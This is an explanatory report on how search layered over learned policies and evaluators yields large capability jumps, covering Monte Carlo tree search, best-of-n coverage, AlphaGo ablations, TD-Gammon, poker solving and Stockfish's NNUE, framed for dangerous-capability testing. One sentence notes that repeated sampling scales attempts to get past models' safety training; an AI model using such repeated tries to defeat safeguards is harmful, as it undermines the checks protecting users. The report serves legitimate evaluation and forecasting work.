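# Search on Top of Learned Evaluators as a Source of Sudden AI Capability Gains

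## What does it mean to add search to a learned evaluator?

Many of the strongest AI systems combine a neural network with a search procedure. The network has learned, from examples or from practice, to propose options or to judge them. The search procedure is an ordinary program that runs the network repeatedly to explore several possibilities before the system chooses one. In March 2016, a system of this kind, DeepMind's AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. The same combination appears in chess engines, theorem provers, and language models that generate many answers and return one.

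A developer can add a search to a trained network without changing the network, or give an existing search more time, and the combined system may then perform well above the network alone. Anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities or forecasts what next year's systems will do needs to know how large that difference tends to be.

Suppose someone only half remembers the four-digit code to their suitcase. Some codes come to mind more readily than others, such as a birthday or the end of an old phone number. A policy is a source of suggestions like this, some likelier than others. Each candidate also feels more or less familiar, even when only two digits are in place, and that feeling acts as an evaluator. The lock is a checker because it either opens or doesn't, without any judgement. Going through several codes instead of relying on the first is search, and the minutes it takes correspond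 to inference compute.

In AI systems, a policy is a trained model that proposes moves, proof steps or answers, usually with a probability for each. An evaluator is a trained model that scores a position, a partial solution or a finished answer. Game programmers call evaluators value networks, and people who work on language models call them reward models. A checker is an untrained program that decides correctness by fixed rules, such as a proof assistant, which verifies every step of a formal proof, or a test suite that programmers run on their code.

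Inference compute (or test-time compute) is the computation a trained model uses when it runs, rather than during training. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish sequential use, in which a model works longer on one line of thought, from parallel use, in which it produces many separate samples. Like many researchers, they call AlphaGo's value network a "verifier", but an evaluator can be wrong, and a search that ranks thousands of candidates by the evaluator's scores will also turn up candidates that the evaluator overrates.

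### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and concentrates on those that look promising or that it has hardly explored. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes the older version, in which every simulated line ends in a rollout, where the program plays random moves to the end of the game and records who won. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) presents AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts and relies on the network's evaluation alone.

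For every move in the tree the program keeps a few numbers. P is the probability that the policy gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have gone through it so far, and Q is the average of the evaluations that those simulations produced. At each position the program picks the move with the largest Q + U, where

U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N)

and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. For a given position, then, U is proportional to P/(1 + N). It is large for moves that the policy favours and shrinks as visits pile up.

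Suppose a player has three moves, the search has run nine simulations, c is 1, and Q runs from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

*Select.* Move B has the highest sum, so the program plays B in the tenth simulation. It then uses the same rule to choose the opponent's reply, and continues alternating sides until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

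*Expand.* The program adds that position, along with its legal moves, each with zero visits.

*Evaluate.* The network runs once on the new position. It gives a probability for each move available there and a value for the position, say 0.70 for the player choosing between A, B and C.

The *backup* step adds a visit to every move along the path and updates each move's average. B now has three visits and a Q of (0.55 + 0.55 + 0.70)/3 = 0.60.

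On the next round, B's sum is 0.84 and A's is 0.77, so B gets another simulation. If that simulation returns a value of 0.20, B's average drops to 0.50 and its sum to 0.70. A's sum is now 0.78, so A gets the next simulation. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds. Anthony and colleagues note that the policy keeps the tree narrow. The evaluator also keeps it shallow, because the program no longer has to play each line to the end to estimate its value.

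### Alpha-beta search and best-of-n

Alpha-beta search, the standard method of chess programs for decades, looks ahead some number of moves and scores the positions at the end. Instead of averaging these scores, it passes them back up on the assumption that each side picks the move that is best for itself. It also skips branches that cannot affect the decision. Once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it skips the other replies to that move. If every position had 36 legal moves, looking four half-moves ahead would mean about 1.7 million final positions. If the program happened to try the best moves first, pruning would reduce that to fewer than 3,000 without changing the move it chooses.

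Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, suggested that averaging suits neural evaluators better than alpha-beta search does. A network misjudges some positions, and averaging over many positions tends to cancel these errors, while alpha-beta carries the largest one up to the root. Their program AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and beat Stockfish, an alpha-beta engine that examined 70 million. The suggestion was reasonable but is not a general rule, since Stockfish adopted a neural evaluator in 2020 and kept alpha-beta.

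In best-of-n search, the policy produces n complete answers, an evaluator or a checker rates them, and the system keeps the highest-rated one, without building a tree. It is the easiest search to analyse, and it shows most clearly how a model can be capable of something it almost never does.

### Two per cent, a hundred times

Take a model that answers a certain hard question correctly 2% of the time. Someone who asks once will probably conclude that the question is beyond it. Now let the model try 100 times, each time from a fresh start, and let a perfect checker pick out a correct answer if there is one. The system fails only if every try fails. One try fails with probability 0.98, so all of them fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13, and the chance of success is

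1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

Ten tries would give 18%, and passing 50% takes 35. The model is the same throughout, so the gap between 2% and 87% is latent capability, meaning performance that a fixed model can reach with more search, or with better prompting and tools, but does not reach in default use.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that checking is perfect. If nobody can tell the right answers from the wrong ones, picking one of the hundred at random returns the success rate to 2%. Even a fairly good evaluator loses much of the gain. One that accepts every correct answer but also 2% of the incorrect ones would accept about two of each on average.

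The other is independence, meaning that one failure must not make the next more likely. A suitcase owner who keeps trying the same wrong birthday is not making new attempts. When a language model answers a single question repeatedly, fresh random sampling makes the attempts independent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) tested the formula on mathematics problems and on attempts to get past models' safety training, and found that the results on each problem followed the predicted exponential curve.

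The formula misleads when it is applied to a benchmark average. After 100 tries, an average score of 2% rises to 87% if every question has a 2% chance of being solved on each try, but stays at 2% if the model always solves two questions in a hundred and never solves the rest. Real benchmarks fall in between, often far below the higher figure. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), Gemma-2B, a small language model, attempted competitive programming problems 10,000 times each, with test cases used to check its answers. Its single-try score was 0.02%, which would have risen to 86% if every problem had the same odds. The measured score was 7.1%, still a gain of more than 300-fold.

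Schaeffer and colleagues trace the slower rise to a tail of problems that each try has only a tiny chance of solving. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows more generally that using the average difficulty in place of the full spread overstates what repeated tries will cover, even when the tries are independent.

Current models behave the same way. On the auditing tasks of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solves 69% in one try and 87% within eight. If every task had the same odds of success, it would solve more than 99.9% within eight. It also solves 44% of the tasks in all eight runs, where equal odds would give 5%. So it solved more than half of the tasks either every time or never. A smaller test in *CUA-SWE* (2026) had a similar result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three, where equal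 odds would give about 22 by the third.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k attempts. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing n samples, where n is larger than k, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer. The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a toy case with three problems, which one model solves with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single try, the first model scores 53% and the second 13%. After 100 tries, the first reaches only 70%, because it still usually fails the first problem, while the second reaches nearly 100%. Training can cause a similar reversal by raising a model's single-try score while lowering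 its coverage at 256 tries, which is why *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) plots coverage from one try to 256.

Any claim about latent capability must also include the number of tries allowed. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would solve every problem with unlimited tries. But the Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the same programming problems in 10,000 tries per problem.

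### Measuring gains in games

In games a success rate depends on the opponent, so researchers use Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 means 0.91.

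Anthony and colleagues give an example from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Doubling the simulations in a plain tree search gave it a 56% win rate, which the formula converts to a lead of about 40 points. Adding a trained policy to guide the same search gave a 97% win rate against the plain version, or roughly 600 points, but made the search run half as fast. The 600-point figure is imprecise because a 96% win rate would give 550 points and a 98% win rate would give 675.

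A gain of 100 Elo points in one game also need not represent as much progress as the same gain in another. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them, and Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero paper that frequent draws in top-level chess compress the Elo scale compared with Go.

### Three arrangements

When people credit "search" with a jump in performance, they may have any of three different experiments in mind.

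In post-hoc search, someone freezes a trained network's weights and compares its performance with and without search, so any difference comes from the search. This is the only method that measures latent capability directly. Alsakka (2026) does this at a hobbyist's scale in *Parameters, data, search, and latency in a small chess evaluator*, adding Monte Carlo tree search to a frozen chess network with 3.45 million parameters. DeepMind made the same comparison when it entered AlphaGo Zero's network, without search, in a tournament alongside the full program, which finished some 2,100 Elo points higher.

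Search can also run inside the training loop. In Anthony and colleagues' version, called expert iteration, the network plays games against itself, and a tree search guided by the network finds better moves for positions from those games. The network then trains to imitate the search's choices, and the improved network guides a stronger search in the next round. They compare this to a human player whose slow analysis improves their quick intuitions, which in turn improve the analysis. AlphaGo Zero learned by a similar cycle. Training brought its network's move probabilities closer to the search's visit counts, and its value estimates closer to the actual results of the games.

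Training a network on a search's moves stores much of what the search finds in the network's weights. In Hex, a network trained on the moves of a 10,000-simulation tree search won 87 of 162 games against that search while using no look-ahead itself. So when a program trained with search overtakes an older rival, its margin reflects millions of practice games as well as the search it runs during play, and we cannot use that margin to estimate how much search would add to a network that is already trained.

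The third experiment puts a learned evaluator into an existing search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 90 Elo points from such a change, with alpha-beta search used both before and after. That gain measures the value of better evaluation to an engine that already searches. The 600-point gain in Hex is of the same kind, because there too the network was added to an existing search.

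Language models that reason at length before they answer don't fit these distinctions neatly. Training has taught them to try an approach, check it and back out within a single response, so the policy itself does some of the search. Researchers can't always switch that search off to compare performance with and without it.

### The claim

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one. The reference class here consists of systems that use inference compute to run a search on the output of a trained policy, a trained evaluator, or both. It includes AlphaGo and its relatives, chess engines with neural evaluation, theorem provers, and language models given extra compute at inference. It excludes IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, because people wrote its evaluation by hand.

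Ellis-Mohr and colleagues treat game programs and language models as one line of development, in which one component generates options and another judges them. They also concede the main objection to this view, that the space of possible moves in a game is far more constrained than the space of possible texts. Games also have exact rules for who has won, so a large gain in Go is better evidence about theorem proving, where a checker exists, than about drafting a business plan, which has no such checker.

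*AI Search The Bitter-er Lesson*, an essay that takes computer chess as its precedent, makes the boldest version of the case. It proposes that giving search to foundation models (large general-purpose models) "might upend Scaling Laws", the regularities that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. This report examines the narrower, more testable claim that combining a learned policy or evaluator with search has repeatedly, and in quite different fields, produced gains that were large compared with what the network could do alone and fast compared with earlier progress.

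## How much did search add in Go, backgammon and poker?

Researchers measured the effect of search early and carefully in backgammon. Around 1991 Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself. On its turn the program scored every position it could reach and moved to the one with the highest score. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the training: each move shifts the network's previous estimate towards its new one, and the end of the game shifts it towards the actual result. Deep search was impractical because 21 possible dice rolls with about 20 legal moves each give more than 400 continuations per half-move.

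TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points in 51 games against world-class players, where a plain win counts as one point. Version 2.0 lost 7 points in 38 games. It looked one half-move further ahead but had also trained for longer, so we can't tell from the match results how much each change helped. Version 3.0 is a cleaner comparison. According to the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon*, it kept version 2.1's network size and number of training games and added another half-move of lookahead, for an estimated gain of 0.07 to 0.08 points per game. Version 1.0 had trailed the best humans by about 0.25 points per game.

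Tesauro and Galperin, in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996), tried a heavier search on fixed networks. For each candidate move, their program played the game forward many times with random dice, using the network to choose both sides' moves, and averaged the outcomes. With the larger networks, it stopped each line after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. They measured the expected points each player lost per move on about 800 test positions.

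| Player | Points lost per move |
|---|---|
| Small network, no lookahead | 0.0152 |
| Small network, thorough search | 0.0032 |
| TD-Gammon, no lookahead | 0.0120 |
| TD-Gammon, one further half-move | 0.0084 |
| TD-Gammon, fast search | 0.0027 |
| TD-Gammon, thorough search | 0.0018 |
| Best humans (estimate) | 0.005–0.006 |

The thorough search cut TD-Gammon's losses by a factor of 6.6, and took 65 seconds a move on a 32-processor supercomputer. That factor probably overstates the gain, because the test's "correct" answers came from TD-Gammon's own network. The small network's losses still fell by a factor of 4.8, although it had not supplied the answers. Search also helped in actual games, at least for weaker players. A very simple network lost 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon playing without lookahead, but about broke even against it when given a search.

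None of these networks had trained on the results of a search, so the gains measure latent capability directly. Tesauro and Galperin expected some improvement, since theory guarantees it, but its size surprised them. Stronger networks tended to gain more, starting from a factor of 2.5 for random play. They also proposed training a network on the search's results, which AlphaGo Zero did two decades later.

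### AlphaGo's parts, separately and together

Silver, Huang and colleagues examined AlphaGo's components separately in a similar way in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). Its policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. A second copy of that network improved further through self-play, and the value network learned to predict who would win when this second copy played itself. AlphaGo also had a crude rollout policy that chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. To score a position, the search averaged the value network's estimate with the result of playing the game out once using the rollout policy.

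Each version below had 5 seconds a move on the same machine. Only the first played without search. Versions without the policy network used simple pattern-matching to suggest moves.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
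| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |

The policy network alone and the rollout search alone were about equally strong, and both were well below Crazy Stone, the best commercial program, which was rated 1,929. Combining the policy network with rollout search raised the rating to 2,416. The value network added another 474 points, making the full system 1,373 points stronger than the policy network alone.

That total depends on which network is the baseline. The self-play copy of the policy network beat the human-trained copy in more than 80% of games, which would put it near 1,760 Elo and shrink the gain to about 1,130. Yet AlphaGo searched with the human-trained copy, because the full program played better with it. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because human players spread their choices over several promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on one. They also tried a larger policy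 network that averaged its predictions over eight orientations of the board. It won 69% of games against AlphaGo's usual network when both played without search, but only 5% when both were used in AlphaGo's search, because each evaluation took more than eleven times as long. A network's strength without search can therefore be a poor guide to how well a program will play when it searches with that network.

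More hardware helped, with sharply diminishing returns. At 2 seconds a move, going from one graphics processor to two added 557 Elo points, going from two to four added 112, and going from four to eight added 40. A version spread over many machines, with 176 graphics processors, rated 250 points above the single machine with eight. Increasing the number to 280 added another 28 points.

### A gap of 2,130 points

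The largest figure comes from AlphaGo Zero's tournament, in which Silver and colleagues gave each program 5 seconds a move. Without search, the network played whichever move it gave the highest probability.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | 4,858 |
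| AlphaGo Zero, full program | 5,185 |

Without any lookahead, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors. Adding search on a single machine made it stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo.

Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points gives the network an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(2130/400)), or about one win in 211,000 games, which is too rare to have been observed. Even a player that wins 100 games out of 100 might have a true win rate of 97%, a lead of about 600 points, or of 99.99%, a lead of 1,600. Rating systems estimate larger gaps by adding up the gaps between intermediate opponents, so the total is only as reliable as the least reliable of those gaps. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master is well supported, since the ratings imply that it should win 87% of games and it won 89 of 100 in a separate match. The gap of 1,119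 points between Master and AlphaGo Lee is less well supported, because the tournament had no player rated between them and Lee would win only about one game in 630 against Master.

Adding up rating gaps also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that anyone who beats a strong player will beat a weak one more easily. The 2016 AlphaGo tests contain an exception. The policy network without search was rated 1,517, and the version with a value network and rollouts but no policy network was rated 2,077. With that gap, the policy network should have won about 4% of the games between them, but it won 48%, with a confidence interval of 33% to 65%.

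Programs that descend from one another may also exploit weaknesses that other opponents would not. The AlphaGo Zero tournament included the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to keep self-play bias from inflating AlphaGo's ratings. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated that one AlphaZero player would rate between 3,174 and 3,813 on the human professional scale, depending on which opponent was used to link that scale to the programs' ratings. So the AlphaGo Zero tournament establishes the order of the players and shows that search had a very large effect, but the figure of 2,130 could easily be wrong by several hundred points.

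### Training a network on its own search

AlphaGo Zero's network learned by expert iteration. Training began with random weights and repeated four steps.

1. *Play.* The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. The search turns its visit counts into a probability for each move, written π. For the first 30 moves of a game the program draws moves at random according to π, for variety, and after that it plays the most visited move.
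2. *Record.* When a game ends, the program stores each position with its π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
3. *Train.* The network, given a stored position, outputs its own move probabilities p and a predicted result v. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on positions from the latest 500,000 games.
4. *Compare.* After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one, both using search. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the self-play.

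The loss is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the legal moves. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. The third, in which θ stands for the network's weights and c is a small constant, discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives two moves 60% and 40%, and the search, having looked further, prefers 20% and 80%. The second term is then 0.84, and training can bring it down to 0.50 by moving the network all the way to the search's view. The next search starts from there.

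In 40 days the program played 29 million such games. A shorter run, with a smaller network, overtook AlphaGo Lee within 36 hours.

The search used in training can be shallower than the one used in play. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained AlphaZero on the full-size board with 4, 16, 64 or 256 simulations per move, and it learned most efficiently with 16. On a 9×9 board, training with 2 simulations levelled off at a win rate below 20% against a reference program, while training with 4 reached about 85%.

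### Is the gap latent capability?

AlphaGo Zero's network had trained on search results from 29 million games. This distorts the comparison in both directions, so the 2,130 points don't reliably measure latent capability.

Training the network to imitate the search made it stronger on its own, which narrows the gap. Other factors widen it. The same training suited the network to use inside the search, because it learned to predict the winners of games in which both sides searched, and its designers tuned the search settings to match it. The network-only player also made no use of the value prediction, although even one step of lookahead would have let it compare positions. Nobody has measured how these effects balance, so the 2,130-point gap cannot be treated as an upper or a lower limit on what search would add to a network trained without it.

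The 2016 program is better evidence because its policy network had only imitated humans and its value network had learned from games that a policy network played without search. AlphaGo Lee's value network already learned from games that AlphaGo had played with search, an early step towards the later loop. The cleanest comparison excludes the value network. Adding a tree search and the crude rollout policy, which had also learned from human games, raised the unchanged policy network's Elo rating from 1,517 to 2,416.

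The 900-point estimate also relies on results against a chain of opponents. In direct games, the searching version won 96% (interval 79% to 99%), which corresponds to a lead of about 550 points (230 to 800). A gain of several hundred points from post-hoc search in Go is therefore well supported, but a gain of 2,000 is not.

### Doubling the search

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt AlphaZero's training for Go and released the program publicly. With about 80,000 simulations a move, an early model won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Doubling the number of simulations raised the final model's rating by about 200 Elo points. They conclude that the size of the network was limiting the program's strength.

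Other Go results show gains of roughly the same size. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reproduces ratings in which an AlphaZero network gained 1,040 points when its search grew from 800 simulations to 16,000, or about 240 per doubling. These comparisons, like AlphaGo Zero's, use networks that had trained on search, and ratings from games between closely related programs tend to be inflated. Tian and colleagues point out that a rating based on matches between successive models keeps rising as long as each model beats the one just before it, even if it has got worse against older ones. They also got higher ratings when they compared models at shorter intervals.

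The trouble these networks had learning ladders may explain why search still added so much in Go. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, sometimes across the whole board. A single stone far away can decide the outcome, so a player has to follow the sequence to its end. Human beginners learn ladders early, but ELF OpenGo's network learned them slowly and never fully mastered them, and AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Without search, a network has to recognise the result in one pass instead of playing the sequence out move by move.

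### Poker and hidden cards

In Go and backgammon both players see the whole position, so a program can choose a move by analysing only what lies ahead. This doesn't work in poker, because the best play can also depend on what a player could have gained by acting differently earlier in the hand. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin-toss game.

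Ann and Ben play a game in which only Ann sees how a coin lands. She can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents if it shows heads and costs her 50 cents if it shows tails. Or she can play on and let Ben guess, in which case she loses a dollar if he is right and wins a dollar if he is wrong. Ben's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing on is then worth as much to Ann as selling, whichever way the coin lands, and she averages zero. If the two selling prices are swapped, Ben should guess heads 75% of the time, although nothing that happens after Ann plays on has changed. A search that starts at Ben's turn cannot find the right strategy, because it depends on what Ann could have earned by selling.

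Poker programs therefore began with a blueprint, a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. Full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve. During play, the program can search for a better strategy for the current situation. The obvious method, which assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, can go badly wrong. In one of Brown and Sandholm's examples, Ann's blueprint has her play on more often with heads than with tails, so the search has Ben always guess heads. Ann can then sell the coin whenever it lands heads, play on whenever it lands tails, and average 75 cents a round.

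A safer search lets the opponent, in the calculation, decline to enter the situation and take what she could have earned against the blueprint. This guarantees that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the old one. Stopping the search partway is also a problem, because the value of a position depends on how both players will continue. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos let the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the game, so the search has to account for each of them.

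Libratus used safe search and beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017, according to Brown's *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*. Its predecessor, Claudico, had lost to four professionals in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per 100 hands, according to Brown's lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026). The two programs differed in more than search, so the change in results does not measure what search added. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, searched only a few moves ahead. Pluribus ran on 28 processor cores, and its blueprint cost less than $150 to compute, compared with about $100,000 for Libratus.

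Brown has said in talks that letting a poker program think for about 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The model was a blueprint, a large table of strategies computed through self-play, with no neural network. According to his slides, the comparison comes from a medium-sized poker game in his 2017 paper with Sandholm. In a game of that size, researchers can calculate exploitability (how much a perfect opponent would win) for blueprints of different sizes, with and without search. They can then ask how large a blueprint would have to be without search to do as well as a smaller one with search.

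This is a clean post-hoc comparison because the blueprint is the same with and without search. But the factor of 100,000 is almost certainly extrapolated from smaller blueprints, and it applies to one reduced game. The notes to Latent Space's interview with Brown, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), equate test-time compute in general with a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in model size.

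## What did learned evaluation do for chess engines?

Chess programmers had strong search decades before they had a good learned evaluator, so chess shows the effect of adding a learned evaluator to existing search, the reverse of the Go experiment. Until 2020, Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, scored positions with a handwritten formula that gave points for features such as an extra rook or a sheltered king. In August 2020, its developers added a small neural network that could replace the formula, and kept the alpha-beta search.

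### A network that rarely starts from scratch

Stockfish's search needs scores for tens of millions of positions a second, and a conventional deep network is far too slow. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, manages about 40,000 positions a second, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*. In 2018 Yu Nasu, a programmer of shogi (Japanese chess), proposed the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. It exploits the fact that neighbouring positions in a search differ by only one move.

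Stockfish's first network had two halves, one for each king. In the white king's half, every input stood for a combination such as "white king on g1, black knight on f6". There were about 41,000 combinations, from 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece and 64 squares for that piece. No more than 30 could be true at once, because a board holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings. Each input had 256 weights. For each half, the first layer added up the weights of the true inputs to get 256 totals, which the engine stored.

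If the knight moves from f6 to d5, two inputs change in each half, so the engine subtracts the 256 weights for the old square and adds the 256 for the new one. This takes 512 operations per half, while computing a half from scratch could take 7,680. A capture changes three inputs. A king move takes more work because every input in that king's half depends on the king's position, so the engine has to rebuild the half.

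According to the wiki article *Stockfish NNUE*, the rest of the network has only about 17,000 weights, in layers of 32, 32 and one unit that take the 512 totals as input. The arithmetic uses 8-bit and 16-bit integers, which an ordinary processor can handle many at a time, so Stockfish needs no graphics card. When the developers switched off the incremental updates in a 2023 version, it lost 46% of its speed and about 68 Elo points of strength, according to Stockfish's *Useful data*.

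Stockfish produced the network's training scores by searching millions of positions to a moderate depth with its handwritten formula. The network learned to predict the result of each search from the position alone, so it gives in one pass an estimate that the formula could reach only by looking ahead. Putting the network back into the search amounts to one round of the cycle that AlphaGo Zero repeated throughout its training.

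### Ninety points at half the speed

In the first official test, the engine with the network played 60,000 fast games against the engine with the formula, each on one processor thread. It won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Stockfish's developers calculated its lead as 92.8 Elo points, give or take 2.1. Over 40,000 games on eight threads, the lead was 89.5 points.

The network had this lead even though it examined about half as many positions. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* puts the network's speed at more than 50 million positions a second. In older tests by Stockfish's developers, with games as fast as those in the 60,000-game test, eight times the thinking time added about 390 points, or 130 per doubling. At that rate, the network might have led by about 220 points if it had examined as many positions. This estimate is rough because it adds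 up ratings from separate matches.

Estimates of the gain from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, vary more. Doggers reported 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, while a later tournament among releases gave 174 to 217 points, depending on the openings. Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent rating list, shows a gain of 168 points in very fast games but 90 in the longest games it tests. All these figures include the effects of eight months of other changes to the engine.

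More thinking time produces more draws, which pull ratings together, so the smaller gain in longer games does not necessarily mean that deep search makes evaluation less important. Ratings can understate an improvement in longer games, as later releases show. From balanced openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 108 points in fast games and by 72 in games six times as long. Yet to play on equal terms, Stockfish 14 needed about six times its opponent's thinking time in the fast games and about 16 times in the longer ones, although the last figure is extrapolated from tests that stopped at eight times.

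The network kept improving. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the developers trained it on billions of positions evaluated by Stockfish and billions evaluated by Leela. In August 2023 they deleted the handwritten evaluation, which by then was about 250 points weaker than the network. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the deletion removed about a quarter of the code and lowered the engine's rating by 2.35 points over 100,000 games. The loss was small because the engine was using the handwritten evaluation only in lopsided positions.

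The 250 points partly reflect changes to the search, which the developers had spent three years tuning to suit the network. In an informal test described in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, Ben Krik ran Stockfish 16 without its network and found it only 30 to 40 points stronger in blitz than the last version from before the change. This suggests that the work on the search had done little for the old formula.

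Learned evaluation also made chess engines benefit much less from endgame tables, which list the correct result of every position with six or fewer pieces. Access to the tables added 16 points to Stockfish 11's rating, 7 to Stockfish 12's and 3 to Stockfish 15's.

### Stockfish's usual pace

When Stockfish 14 was released, its developers said the engine had gained about 80 Elo points a year over the previous five years. A gain of 90 points is about one year's progress at that rate, but the neural network was added during those five years, so the average already includes part of that gain.

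The ratings in Computer Chess Index allow a fairer comparison.

| Releases | Period | Fast games | Long games | Longest games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | Nov 2016 – Jan 2020 | +126 | +104 | +131 |
| 11 to 12 | Jan – Sep 2020 | +168 | +105 | +90 |
| 12 to 18 | Sep 2020 – Jan 2026 | +227 | +139 | +135 |

Before it adopted a neural network, Stockfish gained 30 to 40 points a year on this list. The step to Stockfish 12 took less than eight months and equaled about four years of earlier progress in fast games and about two in the longest games. In the developers' own tournament, Stockfish gained 50 to 60 points a year from 2016 to 2020, and the step equaled three to three and a half years of progress at that pace.

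According to its release notes, Stockfish 11 was 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8, which dates from November 2016. That is a gain of about 47 points a year. The notes could suggest 75 points a year, because they describe the older version as the one that had lost to AlphaZero "two years ago".

The 90-point gain of August 2020 is the best measure of the network's own contribution, because the comparison changed only the evaluation. At 40 to 60 points a year, a gain of that size would take one and a half to a little over two years. Copeland likewise put the first month's gain at about two years of traditional improvement.

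### What search still adds

A later revision of Stockfish's *Useful data* reports games in which the engine played itself with one side searching one half-move deeper. Depth 2 beat depth 1 by 170 points, depth 8 beat depth 7 by 191, and depth 18 beat depth 17 by 52. The 17 steps from depth 1 to depth 18 add up to about 1,950 points, all with the same evaluator. From the starting position, Stockfish 17 reaches depth 18 after searching fewer than 300,000 positions, which takes a fraction of a second.

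That total has the usual weakness of chained ratings, and it comes from games an engine played against itself. Still, search clearly adds far more to Stockfish than the network did. The network is tiny, and its developers built it to work inside a search, so nobody would expect it to play well alone.

AlphaZero combined a much larger network with a much narrower search. In its first match with Stockfish, it examined one position for every 875 that Stockfish examined. In a later 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. That score converts to a lead of only 52 Elo points, because 84% of the games were draws. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

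AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, far fewer than the 50 million that Stockfish examines with NNUE, but it did far more arithmetic. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) counts about 1.8 billion arithmetic operations for one pass through an AlphaZero network, compared with tens of thousands for Stockfish's first neural network.

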